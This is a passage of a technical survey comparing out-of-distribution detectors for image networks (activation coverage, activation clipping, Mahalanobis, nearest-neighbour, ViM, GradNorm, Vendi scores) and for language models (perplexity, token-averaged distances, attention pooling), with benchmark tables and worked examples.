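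|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, far-OOD | 91.51% | 92.79% | 93.21% | 92.17% | 90.38% |

An intermediate setting works best, as a nearly binary record is 1.7 points worse and an uncapped density is 2.8 points worse. A graded measure of each unit therefore helps until differences between common and very common states start to add noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss at high $r$ to groups of similar training images, which make some states look unusually well covered. The test covers one layer group on one dataset, but it isolates the effect of the cutoff at each unit by keeping the rest of the detector fixed.

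On far-OOD inputs, NAC reached an average AUROC of 94.60% on CIFAR-10, 86.98% on CIFAR-100 and 95.29% on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. Weighted BBAS had similar results on the same benchmarks, although Liu and colleagues tuned NAC's settings on OpenOOD's validation data and Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use that data. NAC did worse than MSP on photographs of scenes with CIFAR-100 as ID data, where its AUROC was 73.05% and MSP's was 79.22%.

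Some of NAC's performance comes from how it defines a unit's state. On ImageNet, NAC with raw activations accepted 35.72% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Multiplying the activations by their influence on the output reduced this to 16.58%. NAC's lead over other methods therefore doesn't show how much a density improves on a range.

### Clipping activations before pooling them

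ReAct, ASH and SCALE alter individual activations in a late layer, recompute the logits, and then usually apply the energy score. They don't use exceedances as evidence of novelty.

ReAct caps every activation at a fixed value, often a high percentile of the activations on ID data. This helps if OOD images strongly activate a few units, because those units can produce a large logit, which makes the image count as more familiar under the energy score. Suppose the truck logit is the sum of three units. A photograph of a truck gives 3, 3 and 3, for a logit of 9. An OOD image gives 9, 0.5 and 0.5, for a higher logit of 10. Capping the activations at 3 leaves the photograph's logit at 9 and lowers the OOD image's logit to 4.

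A box monitor would flag the activation of 9. ReAct discards the information the monitor uses, since it clips activations of 3.1 and 9 to the same value, but it still improves detection. The energy score counts strong activations as evidence for the known classes, so removing the excess corrects an error in the score. Whether a limit on each unit helps depends on how the excess would have affected the pooled score.

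For each image, ASH sets the lowest activations, often most of them, to zero and uses the image's total activation to adjust the rest. One version sets every remaining activation to the original total divided by the number of remaining activations. Another multiplies the remaining activations by $e^{T/T_{\text{top}}}$, where $T$ is the total before pruning and $T_{\text{top}}$ is the total after pruning.

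SCALE uses the same kind of factor but multiplies all the activations by it and removes none. The factor is larger when activation is spread over many units. For example, activations of 4, 4, 1 and 1 total 10 and the top half total 8, so the factor is $e^{10/8} \approx 3.5$. Activations of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 also total 10, but the top half total 9.5, so the factor is $e^{10/9.5} \approx 2.9$. SCALE is a graded, pooled method because the whole layer determines the factor.

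The table gives AUROCs for these methods on far-OOD inputs, in per cent, which Yahiaoui and colleagues collected from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard. The last two rows are for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The comparison has no SCALE results for them.

| ID data and network | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.21 | 90.42 | 78.49 | 86.39 |
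| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.77 | 80.39 | 80.58 | 81.42 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 90.86 | 92.31 | 93.90 | 93.98 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 89.47 | 93.67 | 95.74 | 96.53 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 78.98 | 85.69 | 51.56 | – |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | 81.32 | 88.23 | 44.64 | – |

All three methods improve on the energy score with the ImageNet ResNets but do worse than it on CIFAR-10. SCALE has the highest AUROC of any method in the ImageNet-1K comparison. It beats ASH on all four ResNet benchmarks, and on the near-OOD inputs for each, so pruning doesn't appear to be what makes ASH work.

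Changing the activations can also affect the classifier's predictions. Liu and colleagues point out that ReAct and ASH can lower accuracy on ID images. A system can avoid this by keeping the original activations for classification, which adds little computation if only a late layer changes.

Strong activations can also be a sign of familiarity. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* that an ID image is much more likely than an OOD image to produce a few strong responses within a channel. Most earlier scores use channel averages, which hide these responses. This finding is compatible with ReAct, which caps the averages, because a channel can have a high average without a sharp peak. A cap may therefore remove noise when applied to the averages but remove useful signal when applied to individual activations.

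### Why ASH fails on transformers

Yahiaoui and colleagues report that ASH's AUROC falls to 51.56% on ViT-B/16 and 44.64% on Swin-T, which is chance level or worse. They don't test why, but the way ASH works suggests a cause.

In a ResNet, ReLU makes every activation before the final layer zero or positive. A low activation means the image lacks a feature, and the sum of the activations measures how strongly the layer responds. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, these activations can also be negative, and a strongly negative one can be as informative as a strongly positive one. ASH removes the negative activations as if they were weak, and its sum no longer measures how strongly the layer responds, because positive and negative values cancel.

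Suppose a layer's activations are 3, 1, −1 and −4, which add up to −1. If ASH keeps the top two and gives each half of the total, both become −0.5, so the strongest positive evidence in the layer turns negative. The version of ASH that scales the survivors would multiply them by $e^{-1/4} \approx 0.78$, which shrinks them, although the method is supposed to strengthen them.

Transformers also apply layer normalization, which sets the mean and spread of each patch's activations to fixed values before a learned adjustment. This removes much of the information about overall activation strength that ASH relies on.

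ReAct's results support this explanation. ReAct caps high values without using the total or removing low values, and it improves energy by about seven points on both transformers. Energy does worse than MSP on the transformers (78.98% against 86.04% on ViT-B/16), so ASH also starts from a weaker score. The transformers were also trained differently from the ResNet, and the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Negative activations can't explain ASH's poor result on CIFAR-10, because the network there uses ReLU.

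BBAS and NAC compare each unit with its own training values, so they don't need activations to be positive. On ViT-B/16, weighted BBAS with the exceedance count has an AUROC of 92.02% on the far-OOD sets, and NAC averages 93.16%. Weighted BBAS also has the highest near-OOD AUROC in its comparison on both transformers (82.33% on ViT-B/16 and 83.02% on Swin-T). NAC's reported lead over all other methods on ImageNet depends on Liu and colleagues averaging the ResNet-50 results with those of the transformer. On ResNet-50 alone, ASH is slightly ahead (95.74% against 95.29%).

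## Scores from the whole representation against output confidence

Box scores and activation shaping handle each unit separately before adding anything up. Other detectors treat the whole representation as one point in a space with a dimension for every unit, and score its position relative to the training data. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and the 1,000 ImageNet logits are weighted sums of them, so the representation holds at least as much information as the output. Any extra information helps only if a score can separate it from the ordinary variation of the 2,048 units.

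### Distance to the nearest class

The Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to OOD detection in 2018, measures how far a representation is from the average of the nearest class. Let $h$ be the representation of an input and $\mu_c$ the average representation of class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely each unit varies around its class average and how each pair of units varies together. The novelty score is

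$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

If the units are uncorrelated, the formula squares each unit's deviation, divides it by that unit's variance and adds up the results. Suppose trucks average (5, 1) on two units with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An image at (7, 1) scores $(2/2)^2=1$. An image at (5, 1.5) scores $(0.5/0.1)^2=25$, although its Euclidean distance from the average is a quarter as large.

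Every class shares the same $\Sigma$. Separate matrices failed for Haroush and colleagues even on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-1K a matrix for 2,048 units has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate from about 1,200 training images per class. But a shared matrix is only accurate if all classes vary in the same way. Suppose that along one unit, trucks have a standard deviation of 3 and dogs of 0.5. The shared variance is the average of 9 and 0.25, or about 4.6. A fox that differs from the average dog by 2 scores only 0.9, although it is four of the dogs' standard deviations away. A truck that differs from the average truck by 5 scores 5.4, although trucks vary that much fairly often.

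### The relative distance

A second problem is that most directions in a large layer say little about which class an image belongs to. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c\Big[(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)-(h-\mu_g)^\top\Sigma_g^{-1}(h-\mu_g)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the average and covariance of all training representations, ignoring the labels. If a direction has the same average and spread in every class, its contributions to the two terms are equal and cancel.

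Suppose trucks average −3 and dogs +3 along one direction, and both average 0 along a second, uncorrelated direction. Each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. With equal numbers of trucks and dogs, the overall variance is 10 along the first direction and 1 along the second.

| Input | Position | Distance to nearest class | Distance to all data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
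| Typical truck | −3, 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Truck in odd lighting | −3, 3 | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| New class between trucks and dogs | 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Image unlike anything in training | −3, 8 | 64 | 64.9 | −0.9 |

The relative distance separates the oddly lit truck from the new class, which the ordinary distance can't do. But the input in the last row, which is unusual only in the second direction, has the same relative distance as a typical truck, even though its ordinary distance is the highest of the four.

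The ordinary distance detects new classes less well as the layer grows. If a layer has 2,048 independent directions, the squared distance of an ID input averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. If a new class deviates by 1.5 standard deviations in each of ten directions, its squared distance is larger by 22.5 on average, about a third of that 64, and the AUROC is about 60%. A distance over those ten directions alone would have an AUROC above 97%.

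An experiment by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fits this account. They kept only the directions in which the training representations vary most, then computed Mahalanobis distances as before. On convolutional networks, the filtered version did better in 50 of 64 comparisons.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score does without averages and covariances. It scales each representation to length 1, giving $z=h/\lVert h\rVert$, and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

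$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

For vectors of length 1, this distance depends only on the angle between them. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.45, and one of 0.6 gives 0.89. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first protects the score against a stray or mislabelled training image nearby. Krumpl (2026), a comparison of detectors across training recipes, includes values of $k$ from 50 to 1,000 in its search settings.

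A class may have any shape under this score, including several separate clusters. However, each new input requires a search through the training set, which for ImageNet-1K means 1.2 million comparisons between vectors of 2,048 numbers.

### Adding, multiplying and weighting by the output

Neither kind of distance uses the classifier's output. Three other scores combine the two sources, each with a different rule.

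ViM, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, adds them. Most of the variation in the training representations lies in a limited number of directions, the principal subspace. ViM measures the length $\lVert r\rVert$ of the part of a representation that lies outside this subspace and treats it as the logit of an extra class:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{z_i}}$$

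The constant $\alpha$ scales the residual norm so that, on average over the training images, the extra logit is as large as the largest real logit. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the extra logit's softmax probability by the numerator gives $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha\lVert r\rVert+E(x))})$, where $E$ is the energy score. ViM therefore ranks inputs by the sum of the scaled residual norm and the energy score.

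The truck and bicycle from the earlier table had energies of −9.01 and −5.01. Suppose their extra logits are 8.4 and 9. ViM gives the truck $1/(1+e^{0.61})=0.35$ and the bicycle $1/(1+e^{-3.99})=0.98$. A bicycle with the truck's logits would score 0.99 if its extra logit were 13.5, so either lower class logits or a higher extra logit can raise the score.

GradNorm, from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, multiplies them, though this isn't obvious from its definition. It compares the softmax probabilities with uniform ones, using the same divergence that neuron activation coverage uses, and takes the gradient of that divergence with respect to the weights of the last layer. The score is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and a low total indicates an OOD input. For a layer with activations $h_i$ and $C$ classes,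 the sum factorises:

$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x)=\frac1C\,U V,\qquad U=\sum_i |h_i|,\qquad V=\sum_{j=1}^{C}|1-C\,p_j|$$

$U$ is the total activation of the layer. When only one class has a probability above $1/C$, $V$ equals $2(C\max_j p_j-1)$, so it ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. The truck and the bicycle have identical softmax probabilities, so both have $V=3.95$ and only $U$ can separate them.

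With ImageNet as ID data and a ResNetv2-101, Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC over four OOD sets of 74.65% for $U$ alone, 81.66% for $V$ alone and 86.31% for their product. Energy reached 82.74% and the Mahalanobis distance 62.02%. Of the rules they compared for pooling the gradient's entries, summing the absolute values worked best and taking the single largest entry worked worst, which suggests that the evidence is spread across many entries. Using the gradients of all layers gave a lower AUROC (81.14%) than using the last layer alone (86.31%).

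The Vendi Novelty Score (VNS), from Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, weights one by the other. It measures how much more diverse a known class would become if the new input joined it. The measure of diversity is the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct items in a set. For $N$ representations of length 1, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\rho=\frac1N\sum hh^\top$. The version that VNS uses for single classes is

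$$\text{VS}_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Ten identical images have a score of 1, and ten images whose representations are all perpendicular have a score of 10. The novelty of $x$ relative to class $c$ is the increase in the logarithm of this score, $\Delta_c(x)=\log\text{VS}_2(\rho_c')-\log\text{VS}_2(\rho_c)$, where $\rho_c'$ includes the new input. Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_c$ of each class and its direction $u_c$. For a class of $N_c$ images, the result is then approximately

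$$N_c\,\Delta_c(x)\approx 2\left(1-\frac{(u_c^\top h)^2}{\lambda_c}\right)$$

The squared projection $(u_c^\top h)^2$ measures how closely the input follows the main direction of the class, and its average over the training images equals $\lambda_c$. If $\lambda_c=0.8$, an input with a squared projection of 0.9 scores −0.25, because it's more typical than the average member and would make the class less diverse. An input with a squared projection of 0.4 scores 1.

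The full score adds up these terms over the $K$ most probable classes:

$$\text{VNS}(x)=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K}N_c\,p_c(x)^{\gamma}\,\Delta_c(x)-g\,S_{\text{global}}(x)$$

$S_{\text{global}}$ is a similar term for the whole training set, and $g$ is 0 or 1. The exponent $\gamma$ matters a good deal. On ResNet-50, Pasarkar and Dieng report the same AUROC for their selected settings as for $\gamma=0.1$. At $\gamma=0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.1% keeps half the weight of one with a probability of 100%. The score of an uncertain image therefore includes positive terms from many classes, so, like weighted box scores, it rises with uncertainty as well as with distance.

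### Results by kind of shift

For ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues give the following AUROCs in OpenOOD.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.25 |

Nearest neighbours and ViM beat MSP by 5 and 7 points on far-OOD but score 5 and 4 points below it on near-OOD. The Mahalanobis distance scores below MSP on both. However, MSP is a weak baseline on far-OOD. The largest logit beats MSP on both kinds of shift, and nearest neighbours beat the largest logit by only 0.6 points on far-OOD and score below it on near-OOD. ViM still beats the largest logit by three points on far-OOD, but its score includes the energy score.

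Pasarkar and Dieng ran a newer set of detectors on the same benchmark. The table averages their results over the near and far sets. GEN is an output score that sums $p^\gamma(1-p)^\gamma$ over the most probable classes. RMDS++ (Maximilian Mueller and Matthias Hein, 2025) is the relative Mahalanobis distance computed on representations scaled to length 1.

| ID data, network and OOD type | MSP | GEN | RMDS++ | VNS |
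|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, near | 88.0 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, near | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, near | 76.0 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16, near | 73.5 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, far | 90.7 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, far | 77.8 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, far | 85.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 96.1 |
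| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16, far | 86.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 92.7 |

RMDS++ doesn't use the output, yet it beats both output scores on near-OOD in three of the four settings. So the near-OOD losses of nearest neighbours, ViM and the plain Mahalanobis distance come from the scores themselves and don't show that the representation lacks the evidence. On CIFAR-100 the near-OOD gain nearly disappears, and even VNS leads GEN by only 0.1 points, though it leads by three points on far-OOD.

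Nearest neighbours show a similar split on the smaller benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 they reach 82.4% on far-OOD, against 77.8% for MSP, and tie with it on near-OOD. On CIFAR-10 they score higher than MSP on both, with 90.6% against 88.0% on near-OOD. Pasarkar and Dieng's nearest-neighbour results for ImageNet are less useful because they are identical for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on every test set, which is probably a copying error in at least one row.

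The representation's contribution to VNS's lead is harder to determine. Without the probability weighting, VNS's average AUROC over all five ImageNet test sets fell from 89.26% to 84.98% on ResNet-50, barely above GEN's 84.60%, but it fell by only 0.2 points on ViT-B/16. Using the top 50 eigenvalues of each class instead of one raised the ResNet-50 average by 0.02 points, so one direction per class holds nearly all the evidence this score can use.

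Combining sources helped other detectors too, though not always. Kernel PCA applies a nonlinear transformation to a representation, then measures how much is lost when the result is compressed into the main directions of the training data. On ResNet-50, it averaged 69.97% alone and 87.43% when Pasarkar and Dieng multiplied it by GEN, which was also better than GEN alone. On ViT-B/16, the product did slightly worse than GEN alone.

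SCALE does better than VNS on ResNet-50, with 81.4% against 79.1% on near-OOD and a slight lead on far-OOD, but its average AUROC drops to 68.58% on ViT-B/16. Including the network itself, VNS took 0.78 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-50, while RMDS++ took 64.66. Fitting VNS to 1% of the ImageNet training images gave an average AUROC of 88.96%, against 88.59% with all of them. Its three settings come from a validation set of random-noise images, which Pasarkar and Dieng acknowledge may not resemble the images a deployed system receives.

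### Which family wins on which network

A detector's one-point lead on one network may be due to luck, and an average over test sets hides which ones it fails on. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier designed their comparison to address these problems. They tested 22 scores, 11 from the logits or softmax and 11 from the last hidden representation, on networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, or Tiny ImageNet. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch with three different methods, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer (ViT). They ran each combination of network and training method five times.

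The statistics work in three steps.

1. Within each combination of OOD set, training method, ID data and metric, they rank all 22 scores. The metrics add up the errors that a system lets through as it accepts more and more inputs, starting with the most familiar.
2. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce.
3. If they do, Conover's test compares the scores in pairs at the 5% level. The output is a group of scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the winner and from one another.

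The pairwise tests don't correct for the number of comparisons. A correction could add members to a winning group but not remove any, so membership in a group is better established than exclusion from it.

| What the score must find | Winners on VGG-13 | Winners on the fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ID images that the network misclassifies | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, largest logit | No single family |
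| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, its residual alone, pNML |

CTM measures the angle between a representation and the average of its class. fDBD estimates the distance to the boundaries between classes, and OOD inputs tend to lie closer to these boundaries. NNGuide adjusts an output score by similarity to the nearest training images. All three are representation scores, while pNML counts as an output score in this study.

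On the convolutional network, then, the best scores use the output when the shift is small and the representation when it is large. OpenOOD's ImageNet results for ResNet-50 show the same trend. On the ViT, however, scores based on residuals or reconstruction errors are among the winners at every distance. A split into only near and far would have hidden some of these differences. For the ViT on CIFAR-100, merging mid with far gives a winning group of eight scores. When the two are kept separate, the winners are kernel PCA for mid-OOD, and ViM and its residual for far-OOD.

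Length normalisation, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into its "++" version, improved the distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT. The normalised distance still rarely reached a winning group on these small datasets. In a supplementary test on ImageNet models, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the unnormalised distance was best in 6%. The original distance's reputation for failing on ImageNet therefore comes partly from the varying length of raw representations, which a single covariance matrix describes badly.

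### What classifier training leaves out

Training a classifier favors only features that separate the known classes. In a well-trained network, this can lead to neural collapse, in which the representations of each class contract towards their average, the class averages spread out symmetrically, and the output weights for each class line up with its average. With 1,000 classes, fully collapsed training data would occupy only 999 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions.

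No score can recover a difference that the network doesn't represent. Suppose a fox differs from a dog mainly in its tail, and no two known classes differed in their tails. Nothing in training pushed the network to represent tails, so the fox's representation may fall on the dogs' average, where any distance from that average is zero. Far-OOD inputs such as textures differ from all known classes in many ways at once, and the network is likely to represent some of those differences.

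In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) found a harmless example of such a blind spot. They averaged the last-layer activations for images of sleeping cats, then measured how much other cat images differed from that average. On both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the distributions of these differences were nearly identical for sleeping and standing cats. One explanation they offer is that ImageNet training never requires a network to tell the poses apart. By contrast, photographs of Turkish roads consistently differed more from the average for Indian roads than other photographs of Indian roads did.

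Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment that controlled the degree of collapse during training, in which stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the network generalise worse. Tight classes leave more empty space between them where an unfamiliar input can land. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own experiments, the VGG-13 networks were close to collapse and the ViTs were far from it. They suggest that the ViTs retain variation from pretraining that their fine-tuned classes don't use, which may be why residual scores work on ViTs.

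They also tested whether collapse predicts which detector to use. A simple model learned to predict, from eight measurements of collapse in a VGG-13, which scores belonged to the winning groups. On ResNet-18 networks, its shortlist of about eight scores reduced the gap to the best available score by 55% on near-OOD, 75% on mid-OOD and 80% on far-OOD, compared with always using CTM, the strongest single choice. A shortlist has an advantage over one fixed score because the comparison counts only its best member, but random shortlists of the same length did worse than the predicted ones, so the measurements did help. They didn't help between more distant architectures, as a random shortlist did about as well on 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned ViTs.

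### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that detectors based on logits succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Under this hypothesis, a bicycle gets low logits because the network detects no cab, headlights or cargo bed, even if no part of the network responds to handlebars.

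The hypothesis predicts that the detector will miss a bicycle leaning against a truck. A photograph of the two contains all the familiar truck features, so it scores as well as any photograph of a truck.

Several results are consistent with this. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the total activation of the last hidden layer tended to be higher on ImageNet images than on OOD images, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 74.65% on its own. SCALE also depends on ID images having a higher average activation. It works on ResNets but fails on transformers, where ID images don't necessarily have higher activations. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe what looks like the predicted failure. Many OOD images have the same kinds of background as ID images, such as branches behind a bird. Ye, Sun and colleagues argue that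 a network that has learned to respond to those backgrounds will respond strongly to OOD images that contain them. When they fine-tuned networks to respond less to background regions of ID images, the activations for real OOD images also shrank.

OOD inputs sometimes activate units far more strongly than ID inputs do, which is why ReAct caps activations. This is the most direct objection to the view that novelty is only missing familiarity, because on that view activations should be low. A defender can answer that a unit that detects wheels will respond strongly to a picture of a hundred wheels. The unit is responding to a familiar feature, so capping its activation would remove false familiarity without detecting anything new.

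ViM's extra logit grows when a representation moves in directions that training images rarely use, which is a positive sign of novelty. On ResNet-50, adding this logit to energy raises the far-OOD AUROC by about three points but lowers the near-OOD AUROC by almost four. The rarely used directions therefore seem to help detect textures and scenes but add mostly noise when the new classes resemble the training classes. The residual doesn't refute Dietterich and Guyer's claim, which concerns logit-based detectors, but it does count against extending that claim to everything a representation contains.

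Scores that fix the length of the representation can't distinguish a weaker component along the familiar direction from stronger components along the others. In VNS, the squared projection onto a class's main direction and the squared length of the rest of the representation add up to 1, so when one falls the other must rise. A high score is therefore equally good evidence for either explanation.

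Ponde and colleagues looked at unfamiliar concepts directly. They took 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars, which ImageNet includes, and of rangoli (South Asian floor patterns) and microscopy, which it doesn't. For each concept $c$, they averaged the activation vectors and rescaled the result to sum to 1, giving a typical pattern $Q_c$. They rescaled each image's own activations in the same way, to $P_x$, and measured the departure:

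$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,Q_c)=\sum_k P_x(k)\log\frac{P_x(k)}{Q_c(k)}$$

On both networks, rangoli and microscopy images differed from their own concept's pattern substantially more than images of cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. The networks also assigned the rangoli and microscopy images to many unrelated ImageNet classes. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the networks still extract useful visual features from these images but organise them less consistently.

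This loosely fits the familiarity hypothesis, since a network with a feature for rangoli would presumably respond to all rangoli images in a similar way. But the evidence is weak. Rescaling every vector to sum to 1 discards the total activation, so the measure can't show whether familiar features were missing or only mixed in unusual proportions. Also, "microscopy" may cover more varied pictures than "cat", which would make the departures larger in any network. An unfamiliar concept as visually uniform as cats would make a better comparison.

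### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

None of these results involve images designed to fool the detector. An attacker who can compute how a score depends on each pixel can repeatedly make small changes to the pixels that lower the score until the input falls below the threshold. ODIN uses a mild form of this technique to improve detection, but it changes every image, whereas an attacker would change only the OOD image. ODIN's changes raise each image's highest softmax probability, which helps because ID images tend to gain more than OOD images.

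Pooled scores are also vulnerable to attack. The Mahalanobis distance, ViM and VNS are smooth functions of the activations, so an attacker can follow their gradients as easily as those of the softmax. A sum may be an easy target. In the earlier example of 100 independent units, a shift of 0.3 in every unit moved the sum by three standard deviations. An attacker who could push each unit back by 0.3 would cancel that shift completely, and no single unit would look unusual. A real attacker controls pixels, not units, so the example shows only that many tiny changes can add up to hide an input from a pooled score, just as they can add up to reveal it.

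Pasarkar and Dieng warn that OOD detectors can fail under adversarial conditions, though their benchmark sets contain no adversarial attacks. They recommend using the detectors alongside monitoring and human oversight.

Adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, shows the network perturbed images while it learns, and it seems to make ordinary OOD detection worse. Krumpl ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks with different ImageNet training recipes and eight OOD sets. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's account of the results, average AUROC rose with classification accuracy from the adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images together. No detector was best for every recipe. Because the study compares recipes, it is better evidence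 of how adversarial training affects ordinary OOD detection than of how much it protects a detector.

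## Language models: combining novelty across tokens

An image network's last hidden layer gives one fixed-length representation per image. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a representation for each one. To give the whole text one novelty score, a detector has to combine these representations, whose number varies from text to text.

### Perplexity

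The simplest score uses only the model's output probabilities. A model that summarises or translates an input $x$ writes one token at a time, choosing each from its vocabulary. Perplexity measures how improbable the $T$ tokens of the output were on average:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity is a form of output confidence, like MSP.

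Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested it as a novelty score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned (continued training) a summarisation model on BBC news articles and trained another model to translate English into French. ID texts came from the same source as the training data. The table gives the summarisation model's AUROCs in per cent.

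| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | News from 38 publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, output tokens | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output tokens | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Perplexity was worse than chance at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles as OOD, perhaps partly because the model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Once such a stock sentence has begun, each next word is nearly certain. If the four words had probabilities of 0.6, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, the perplexity would be 1.16. A good summary can begin and continue in many ways, so its perplexity is higher. On the translation model's nine OOD sets, the AUROC of perplexity ranged from 34% to 66%.

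### Distances between averaged tokens

The other two scores in the table average the last layer's token representations and measure how far the average lies from those of the training texts. The training texts have no classes, so the relative distance needs a different reference, and Ren and colleagues subtract the distance to C4, a large collection of web text. A positive score means the text is closer to general web text than to the training data, after allowing for the spread of each.

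They also trained a simple classifier to separate training texts from web texts. It had a higher AUROC on news than the relative distance (98.9% for CNN and Daily Mail), but gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts largely the same scores. The relative distance placed articles from other publishers between BBC articles and chat dialogues, so it was the better graded measure.

On translation, the relative distance between averaged input tokens reached 80% to 97% on every OOD set except legal texts, where it fell to 39% and no score exceeded 51%. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any test set.

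### Deciding when to withhold an output

A model may summarize an OOD input well, such as a CNN article, so rejecting every OOD input loses useful outputs. In selective generation, a system withholds an output only if the output's predicted quality is low.

Ren and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and computed the rank correlation between the ratings and each score (0 means no relation, 1 means the same order). For BBC articles, perplexity correlated with quality at 0.256 and the relative distance at only 0.053. For chat dialogues, perplexity's correlation fell to 0.068. Perplexity therefore predicts quality better when the inputs resemble the model's training data.

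Adding the two scores works better than using either alone on mixed inputs. Ren and colleagues convert each score to a percentile rank and add the ranks, so a text that is more perplexing than 40% of the others and more distant than 90% scores 130. Over BBC articles and three OOD sets combined, the correlation was 0.415 for the sum, 0.385 for distance and 0.300 for perplexity. Narasimhan and colleagues derived an optimal rejection rule that also adds two scores, one for likely error and one for novelty, before applying a threshold.

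As the share of withheld summaries rose, those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues dropped out first and those of BBC articles last. For translation, the legal texts were among the last to drop out. The detector failed to flag them as OOD, but this did no harm in this case because their translations were among the best.

### What averages and maxima miss

Averaging works poorly if the novelty is sparse. Suppose one token's score shifts by five standard deviations and the scores are independent. The average then has an AUROC of 64% in a text of 100 tokens, as in the earlier example with 100 units, and 57% in a text of 400 tokens.

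Deviations can also cancel when averaged. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts in which each token is represented by two numbers. Every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Each text's average lies near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups, although every OOD token is far from every ID token.

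Taking the score of the most unusual token avoids both problems, but one typing error or rare name can determine that score. The maximum also grows with length. A detector that flags a text when any token scores more than three standard deviations above the mean flags 2.7% of ID texts with 20 independent tokens and 49% of those with 500. A single calibrated threshold can account for the number of units in a layer, which is the same for every input, but a threshold for the maximum over tokens would have to depend on the length of the text.

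### Attention pooling

AP-OOD, which Hofmann and colleagues published in February 2026, learns a weighting between the average and the maximum without changing the language model.

1. Each of $M$ "heads" has a learned vector $w_j$, called a query. The detector multiplies it with every token representation $z_s$ to get one number per token, $w_j^\top z_s$.
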